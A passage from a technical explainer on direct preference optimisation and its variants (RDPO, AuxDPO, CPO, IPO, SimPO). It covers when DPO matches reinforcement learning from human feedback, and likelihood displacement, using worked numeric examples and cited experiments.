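At β = 0.1, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so the best possible answer has a target of 0.23 and should become ten times as likely as under the reference policy. A median answer has a target of −0.27 and should become about one fifteenth as likely. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9 per cent of tests before training, 30.2 after DPO and 32.7 after QRPO. An answer's quantile still depends on the other answers to the same prompt, so QRPO doesn't preserve the level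 of an absolute rating.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the pairs but add the rating gap $g$, the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected one's. They propose two losses, where $\hat\Delta$ is the gap between the implicit rewards:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{RDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat\Delta-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g\Big),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{ML\text{-}RDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)+\frac{(g-\hat\Delta)^2}{2v}$$

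Adding the ratings to the reward in the original objective gives RDPO. Its loss has the same form as the margin loss for ranking reward models, so a pair with a large rating gap needs a large gap in implicit reward. With $\beta = \beta_1$, an implicit gap of 1 and a rating gap of 2, the weight on the pair is 0.73, compared with 0.27 in ordinary DPO. ML-RDPO adds a squared error that pulls the implicit gap towards the rating gap. It can therefore learn from pairs with and without ratings, which RDPO can't. Lower values of $\beta_1$ and $v$ correspond to more trust in the ratings.

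The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested each on two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and ML-RDPO in two. When they swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30 per cent of pairs, RDPO's performance barely changed with $\beta_1=1/10$ but fell quickly with $\beta_1=1/40$. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

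Some of this gain comes from restoring information that UltraFeedback lost when its ratings were converted to pairs. Developers who start with pairwise choices would also have to collect ratings. Both losses also use only the difference between two ratings and ignore their absolute level.

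## When direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning reach the same policy

DPO and reinforcement learning produce the same policy only under certain premises, even though DPO's loss comes from the reinforcement learning objective. Here, reinforcement learning means fitting a ranking reward model to labelled pairs and then finding the policy with the highest average score minus the KL penalty. DPO uses the same pairs, reference policy and β.

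### Agreeing with each other and being right

Both methods minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, reinforcement learning with a reward model's scores and DPO with the policy's implicit rewards. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same sets of scores, ignoring a constant for each prompt, both methods find the same best fit. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for the fitted scores. DPO's policy is already the best one for its implicit rewards, so the two policies are the same. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for any set of labelled pairs, however small, assuming exact optimisation and a policy that can represent the best fit.

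Direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can reach the same policy even when it is not the best policy for the true reward. Five premises have to hold for both methods to reach the best one.

| Premise | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model | The methods still agree, but on a policy that may suit the raters badly |
| The policy can represent the optimum | Reinforcement learning can do better than DPO |
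| The reward model can represent the true reward | DPO can do better than reinforcement learning |
| The data cover the answers that the policy may give | Very different policies fit the labels equally well |
| Data are unlimited and optimisation is exact | Both methods make errors, which may differ in size |

The 70 per cent cycle violates the Bradley–Terry assumption, and both methods then stay at the reference policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO removes the separate reward model but still converts pairwise preferences into single scores.

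### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

DPO's derivation treats the probability of each answer as separately adjustable. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so training that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what DPO does when no setting of the parameters gives the optimal policy. With unlimited labels, it minimises

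$$\sum_{A,B} n_{AB}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{AB}\,\|\,\hat p_{AB}\big)$$

where $n_{AB}$ is the number of comparisons between A and B, $p_{AB}$ is the true probability that raters prefer A, and $\hat p_{AB}$ is the probability that the implicit rewards predict. If the policy can match every true probability, the counts don't matter. If it can't, DPO fits the most common comparisons best and gets others wrong.

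Their main example is equivalent to the email case with a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make both A and B more likely relative to C. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| Training | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
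| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between B and C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

In the last row, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. Raters prefer B to C 73 per cent of the time, and the policy can match this only with θ = −1, which makes the best answer the least likely. The labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so neither noise nor preferences that don't fit the model can explain the failure. Reinforcement learning on the true reward can't end with a lower average reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy incurs no KL penalty.

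Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a correction that adds an adjustable number to each answer's implicit reward. It allows only combinations of numbers that would not change the direction in which reinforcement learning first moves the policy. In the example, adding 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to the implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 gives the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. AuxDPO can then fit every comparison while moving the policy towards A. They report that AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

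DPO can also leave the policy unchanged. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) consider two answers with a reward of 1 and a third with a reward of 0. The policy has the same restriction as before, so it can make the bad answer rarer only by favouring one good answer over the other. Comparisons between the two good answers split evenly, which pulls their probabilities together, while the comparisons with the bad answer push in opposite directions and cancel. If the reference policy is uniform, the policy trained with DPO still gives the bad answer a third of the time. At β = 0.1, the policy trained with reinforcement learning gives it less than 0.01 per cent of the time, because it almost always chooses the same good answer. This works because the reinforcement learning objective depends on the average reward of what the policy produces,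 not on whether the policy reproduces every pairwise preference.

### When the reward model is restricted too

The same restriction can apply to the reward model. Suppose its score for the bad answer must be the average of its scores for the two good ones. The best fit then gives all three the same score, and reinforcement learning returns the reference policy. DPO with an unrestricted policy still finds the optimum. Shi and colleagues determine which method performs better in each case, assuming unlimited labels and exact optimisation.

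| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either can win, but they tie if both models have the same restrictions |

The measure of success is the true reward minus the KL penalty. The table shows which method, if either, does better, but not by how much, and the difference can be tiny. In one example where both models are restricted, DPO's advantage is about 0.000005.

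They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They then compared reinforcement learning with an online version of DPO. Reinforcement learning did better when only the policy was restricted. DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted and also when both were, and the researchers attribute the latter result to a very weak reward model. These results support the theory, but they don't show which restriction is more common in practice, because the researchers imposed both.

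The policy probably lacks capacity more often than the reward model does. A reward model only has to judge finished answers, but a policy has to choose each token according to what is likely to follow, which depends on the reference policy. In the email example, an opening apology has a value of 1.52 because the reference policy then gives a date 40 per cent of the time. If it gave a date 90 per cent of the time, the value would be 1.93, although the reward for every finished email would be the same. A policy trained with DPO must learn these values from labels on whole answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy needs more capacity than a reward model for the same task, which fits the common practice of pairing a large policy with a smaller reward model.

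### How much data each method needs

The same difference can affect how many labels are needed, even when both models can represent the truth. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token answers, where each token is described by $d$ features. Only $k$ of the first token's features affect the reward. A reward model can therefore be learned from fewer labels, because only a few of its weights are non-zero. In DPO, the first token's weights must also reflect the value of the tokens likely to follow it, which can make all $d$ of them non-zero.

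They measure the average squared error in the reward gaps between labelled answers. With $n$ labelled pairs, this error is of order

$$\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad \frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for a reward model that uses at most } k \text{ features}$$

If $d$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 50, then $k\log d$ is about 345, so the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. In this example, 5 per cent of the features are useful. That is realistic according to earlier work the researchers cite, which found that reward models needed only 4 to 8 per cent of their features.

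The result is less decisive for practical training. Finding the best $k$ features exactly can require searching a huge number of combinations. A faster method, which penalises large weights, has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$. With a million pairs in the example, $d/n$ is 0.001 and the faster method's guarantee is 0.019. The faster method may do much better than its guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that it beats DPO. Ordinary reward model training doesn't explicitly select a small set of features, so any advantage would have to come from a tendency of neural networks to find simple solutions.

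The researchers also compared the two methods on 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs, again using GPT-2 Large. The reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer, whether the labels marked the better answer or the safer one. This is more direct evidence than the proof, though it comes from one small model.

When each pair has only one label, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, under both methods. In practice the two methods stop at different points, because early stopping, the learning rate and the network's structure affect a reward model and a policy differently.

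### Answers missing from the data

Suppose the labelled pairs compare A with B and never include C, the brush-off. With the original reference policy and β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when A is 1.8 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18 meets this condition, but so does one that gives them 0.018, 0.010 and 0.972. Both policies have the same DPO loss, although the second nearly always gives the brush-off.

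Reinforcement learning computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so moving towards C increases the penalty. It would reach the second policy only if the reward model scored C at about 5, A at 2 and B at 1. A reward model trained without any answers like C could mistakenly score it that high. But if C's score can't exceed A's, reinforcement learning produces a policy that gives C at most 62 per cent of the time.

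Raheja and Pochhi summarise a theorem by Song and colleagues that generalises this difference. Offline DPO needs "global coverage", meaning the data must include enough of the answers that any policy might give. Online reinforcement learning needs good coverage only of the optimal policy's answers. A hybrid method from the same work keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh answers. In the example, a small penalty of this kind would select the policy that gives C 53 per cent of the time, preventing the drift to 97 per cent. But without any labels for C, nothing in the method would make it rarer.

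Good coverage isn't enough. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, the reference policy gives every answer equally often, but DPO still reverses the order of the best two answers.

### What online DPO can fix

Online DPO samples new answers from the current policy, obtains labels for pairs of them and trains on these pairs with the usual loss. Each round adds information if people or an LLM judge provide the labels, but not if the labels come from a reward model trained on the original pairs.

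New labels solve the coverage problem directly. A policy that drifted towards C would produce many pairs containing C, and training on their labels would then lower the probability of C.

They can also help a restricted policy. Shi and colleagues give an example with three answers, whose rewards are 24, 12 and 0, and a policy that again has one adjustable number with a limit on its size. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model with the same restrictions, so it reaches the same policy as offline DPO, which gives the best answer 59 per cent of the time. Online DPO raises this to 87 per cent. Making the best answer more likely makes the middle one less likely. A third of offline DPO's comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst, and these limit how far it raises the probability of the best answer. Online training makes the middle answer rarer, so those comparisons almost disappear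 from the data.

But fresh answers don't always help. In a version of the earlier example with two equally good answers, online DPO stays at the uniform policy, like offline DPO. This happens even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make DPO's loss behave like the reinforcement learning objective. As soon as the policy favours one good answer, comparisons between the two pull it back.

PILAF's approximation also gets worse when rewards are large or the implicit rewards fit them badly. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4, with neither model restricted. Reinforcement learning's advantage over online DPO grew as the multiplier increased, although in theory both methods have the same optimum.

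### Why a reward model can help without adding information

Swamy and colleagues found that training a reward model on labelled pairs, then using it to score answers sampled from the policy, produced a better policy than training directly on the pairs. This happened even though neither step can add information about people's preferences beyond what the pairs contain.

They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO's loss throughout, so that differences between PPO and DPO couldn't affect the result. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per post and used the one the reward model scored highest as the chosen answer and the one it scored lowest as the rejected answer. With the same settings and number of training steps, online DPO produced better summaries than offline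 DPO, according to GPT-4o. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO on the original labels.

The researchers then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Use the same form of penalty for both methods | Online DPO was still better |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Add prompts, nearly tripling the online data | Almost no further gain |
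| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train everything on answers from a single policy | Online DPO still improved the offline policy |
| Reward models generalise better to new kinds of answers | Compare reward models with implicit rewards | Reward models were better, but also on familiar kinds of answers |

Each of the factors tested could still contribute. The last result also needs explaining, because in theory a reward model and a policy trained from the same starting point on the same data should fit the labels equally well.

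Swamy and colleagues suggest that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. They compare this to a maze. A few examples of successful and unsuccessful routes can teach a reward model that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will find a simple rule that explains the labels. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rules, while offline DPO searches all policies. The reward model adds an assumption that the true reward is simple, not new information, and it helps when that assumption is correct.

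In support of this, they found that a much smaller reward model chose the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A larger one brought no clear benefit. We would expect this if judging summaries is simple, but it could also happen if a shortage of labelled data limited reward models of every size. The explanation fits more of the results than its rivals do, but it was tested on only one task. If it is right, a reward model should bring little benefit on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it.

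### Whether the optimal policy must favour the chosen answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence between the two methods also requires the optimal reinforcement learning policy to give each chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer, because the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy.

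The algebra doesn't need this condition. Suppose a reference policy gives the full apology, A, with probability 0.01 and the brush-off, C, with probability 0.99. The rewards are 2 and 0, and β = 1. For the policy that is optimal for reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(C)}=\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{2}\approx 0.075$$

so it gives A only about 7 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88 per cent of labels favour A. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit rewards predict this percentage, which requires a gap of 2 and therefore the same 7 per cent. The condition fails badly, and the two methods still agree.

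Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO's loss is valid whichever answer the optimal policy favours. But they maintain that the objectives differ, because DPO's loss always pushes up the chosen answer's probability. The loss does this only if every label for a pair favours the same answer.

| Probability of A | Implicit reward gap | DPO loss if 88% of labels favour A | DPO loss if all labels favour A |
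|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 6.8 | 0.81 | 0.001 |

With 88 per cent of labels favouring A, the loss starts to rise once A's probability passes 7 per cent. With unanimous labels, it keeps falling as that probability rises. The proof compares DPO on unanimous labels with reinforcement learning on a true reward gap of 2, which would not produce unanimous labels. A reward model trained on unanimous labels would learn an ever larger gap, so reinforcement learning would also push A's probability towards 1.

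The key step of the proof also doesn't use the condition. That step shows that DPO's loss falls if we raise the chosen answer's probability above the optimal policy's. With unanimous labels, this is true whether or not the optimal policy already favours the chosen answer. So the same argument would show that the methods differ even when the proposed condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

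It is still true, as Ethayarajh and colleagues also warned, that the rejected answer can remain more likely than the preferred one when the reference policy is poor. This can happen with both methods, even when the DPO loss is falling. At β = 0.1, however, the optimal policy in the example gives A more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

It is hard to say how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5 per cent of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. They calculated that the rewards shifted the log-odds by only 0.20 on average, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. With that gap, under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the better answer 50.5 per cent of the time. The rewards were therefore probably not on the scale the formula assumes, and a larger scale would reduce the number of violations. The reference policy's log-odds varied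 far more, with a standard deviation of 47. Differences in length probably explain part of this, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer.

Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the objective. It adds a reward for making chosen answers more likely than rejected ones, with a weight of γ. After an approximation, this becomes DPO's loss with a margin:

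$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat\Delta-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the gap between the implicit rewards. In the example, the sum in square brackets is 101, so γ = 0.026 is enough to make A and C equally likely. For real answers, the formula can't work without some rescaling. If each token of a 200-token answer had a probability of one half, the inverse of the answer's probability would be about $10^{60}$.

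On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 28.9 per cent. The researchers also deliberately weakened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20 to 40 per cent of the dataset. They then trained on the remaining pairs and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Share of the data used to spoil the reference policy | DPO | CPO |
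|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The margin clearly helped when the reference policy was bad. But these experiments compare CPO with DPO, not with reinforcement learning under the same KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with that penalty would also have stayed close to the spoiled reference policy.

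## Failures particular to direct preference optimisation

The DPO loss for a labelled pair depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss.

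### How the chosen answer loses probability

Suppose a labeller prefers the full apology, A, to the brush-off, C, and nobody labels B, the apology without a date.

| | A (chosen) | B (unlabelled) | C (rejected) | DPO loss, β = 1 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| After training | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.05 |

A's implicit reward is log(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 and C's is log(0.05/0.50) = −2.30. The gap is 1.61, which gives a loss of −log σ(1.61) = 0.18. A is now half as likely as before, and all the probability that A and C lost has moved to B.

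The average reward rises here because B is better than C, but the loss doesn't ensure that the average reward will rise. Suppose the labeller had compared A with B instead, and training had moved the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.10, 0.03 and 0.87. The loss would again be 0.18, but the average reward would be 0.23. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

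Training on a single pair can cause displacement in a language model because answers share parameters. If the policy had a separate adjustable number for each answer, training would raise the chosen answer's number and lower the rejected one's, which always makes the chosen answer more likely. Suppose instead that a model places three words on a scale from negative to positive, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1. It scores each word by multiplying the word's position by a shared internal number and adding a constant for that word. Training the model to prefer No to Never increases the internal number, since No is higher on the scale, but this also raises Yes's score relative to No's. The table shows the effect of increasing the internal number by 1.

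| | Never (rejected) | No (chosen) | Yes (unlabelled) | DPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| After | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

Real models represent each word with thousands of numbers, but Razin, Malladi and colleagues prove that a similar rule applies. If training changes only the model's internal representation of the prompt, the words that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the chosen and rejected words are similar, the subtraction largely cancels their shared meaning, and the remaining direction may have little to do with what made the chosen word right.

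A chosen answer can also lose probability because of other pairs in the dataset. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO update makes an answer more likely when its true win rate is higher than the current implicit rewards predict. An answer that wins one comparison but loses most of the others can therefore become less likely.

### From single words to lost refusals

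Earlier explanations of displacement blamed limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues found it with only one prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned three models on the chosen words, then trained each with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. They repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives average probabilities before training and at the lowest point during it.

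| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No with a leading space |
| Gemma, 2 billion | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and Yes with a leading space |

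In the last row, the displacement is benign because the words that gained probability mean the same as the chosen word. When the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning often gained probability. Results were similar without the initial fine-tuning.

For longer answers, they predict displacement from the model's internal representations. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these representations over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

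$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

If $H_c$ is (2, 1) and $H_r$ is (2.4, 1), the score is 5.8 − 5 = 0.8. If $H_r$ is (1, −1), it is 1 − 5 = −4. The researchers divided UltraFeedback into groups of 512 pairs by score and trained on each separately. Chosen answers lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would.

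Training a model with DPO to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin, Malladi and colleagues started with two models that already refused most of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Each model gave two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over other answers, and used a small preference model to choose between two answers of the same kind. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar amounts on unseen prompts.

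For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the label gave no information about whether to refuse. Training reduced the probability of both refusals, and some of that probability went to harmful answers. When the researchers trained separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates fell in both cases.

Filtering the data solved the problem. Refusal rates rose when the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but refusals fell again when they kept more, so this remedy discards at least 85 per cent of the labels. A separate dataset of human-labelled answers from many models caused no displacement even without filtering.

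### When falling likelihoods accompany better answers

DPO often makes models better at following general instructions, so Razin, Malladi and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign for that task. It may do more harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct and probability lost by a correct answer is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to worsen models' performance in mathematics and reasoning.

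A decline in the likelihood of the chosen answers during training isn't always displacement in the sense defined above. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on a model that handles images and text. The implicit reward of the chosen answers rose and then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. The paper treats this as displacement, but implicit rewards start at zero, so the chosen answers were still more likely at the end than before training.

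In fact, we should expect chosen answers to lose some probability in the standard pipeline, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers first, so these answers resemble samples from it. The average log-ratio of the chosen answers is then approximately

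$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The average log-ratio over the reference policy's answers is zero before training and negative once the policy differs from the reference policy. In the email example with β = 1, this average is −0.33 even for the optimal policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. As the chosen summaries in held-out pairs became less likely, the policies' win rates first rose and then fell. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The formula supports only a weaker version of this conclusion, because any movement away from the reference policy makes the average negative, whether the new answers are better or worse.

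Larger models gave a similar result. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses. They used a reward model to compare the policies' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Neither making the chosen answers more likely nor widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers consistently improved performance. A high likelihood for the chosen answers went with better recall of facts, while a slightly lower likelihood went with more varied answers and better results on new prompts.

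Two proposed warning signs that the chosen answer's likelihood has fallen too far are based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is a fall in their entropy after an initial rise. While the chosen answer's tokens are still the most probable, a modest decline spreads probability more evenly among the ten, which raises entropy. If entropy then starts to fall, other tokens are becoming dominant. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, which makes the output more random and can cause the model to switch languages in the middle of an answer. These signs are more informative than the chosen answer's likelihood alone because they give some indication of where the lost probability is going.

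### Why consistent labels push the gap without limit

Like a ranking reward model's loss, the DPO loss has no minimum when every label for a pair favours the same answer. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ideal policy then never gives the rejected answer, however large β is. This is because the Bradley–Terry model assigns a preference a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite, which outweighs any KL penalty.

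The labels for a pair can be unanimous by chance even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, three labels will all favour A 51 per cent of the time. Most pairs have only one label, which can't show any disagreement. The true preference corresponds to an implicit reward gap of 1.39 between A and B, but if every recorded label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond that.

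With β = 0.1, reducing the loss for a pair to 0.01 requires an implicit reward gap of 4.6 between the chosen and rejected answers. The chosen-to-rejected probability ratio must then be about $10^{20}$ times its value under the reference policy. A larger β reduces this factor, but the loss still has no minimum.

Most of this growth eventually has to come from making the rejected answer less likely, which can make the chosen answer less likely too. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the reference policy gives the chosen answer, A, a probability of 0.2 and β = 1, A's implicit reward can't exceed log 5, or about 1.61, while the rejected answer's implicit reward has no lower limit.

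Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is more robust than DPO in practice because developers regularise the reward model. A regularised reward model underfits the preference labels, so the gaps between its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty can still restrain the policy. This protection weakens as β falls. If the reward model scores the preferred response 3 higher than the other, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the preferred response over the other by about 20 at β = 1, but by about $10^{13}$ at β = 0.1. Developers can also stop DPO early, which limits the gap without a separate reward model.

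### IPO's fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' own solution, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximises the average log-odds of beating answers from a fixed policy, minus the KL penalty. IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. Raising a win rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 0.009 to the probability, so making a near-certain win more certain adds little to IPO's objective.

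The resulting loss is a squared error:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}$$

Training moves the gap $h$ towards the target of $1/(2\beta)$, narrowing it if it is already above the target. If people disagree about a pair, their labels give targets with opposite signs, and the best gap is the average of those targets. The table shows the best value of $h$ for two answers with β = 1.

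| Share of labels favouring A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

IPO loses some sensitivity to strong preferences because it treats 99 and 100 per cent agreement almost identically. Its target can also be too small to correct a poor reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still make the rejected answer more likely. For example, if the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.01 and C a probability of 0.99, unanimous labels for A make A more likely than C only if β is below about 0.11.

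IPO doesn't prevent displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability is from its value under the reference policy. In the email example, lowering A from 0.20 to 0.10 and C from 0.50 to 0.15, while raising B to 0.75, gives an IPO loss of almost zero. Razin, Malladi and colleagues also found displacement with IPO in their one-word experiments.

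Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that IPO policies generally stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO policies with the same β, as we would expect from IPO's finite target. But a finite target does not guarantee better answers, and IPO did worse than DPO in the experiments in the paper that introduced SimPO.

### SimPO and the missing reference policy

Because DPO rewards a change in probability, a chosen answer can have a higher implicit reward than the rejected one and still be less likely. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. They argue that this average is close to what guides a model when it generates text, so they use it as the reward:

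$$\ell_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{chosen}}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_{\text{rejected}}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and the margin $\gamma$ requires a larger gap between the two rewards. Without division by length, longer answers would usually score lower. For example, an answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total log-probability of −6.9, and an answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has −10.2. Dividing by length gives −0.69 and −0.51, so the longer answer scores higher. In the paper's experiments, removing the division made the policy write longer but worse answers.

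SimPO needs no reference policy, which saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Meng and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on pairs based on UltraFeedback's prompts and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Before | IPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
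| Fine-tuned from the base model | 8.4% | 11.8% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Released instruction model | 17.1% | 20.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% |

SimPO's lead over DPO was much smaller on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo rated answers from 1 to 10. SimPO scored 6.0 against DPO's 5.9 for the first model, and 6.6 against 6.3 for the second.

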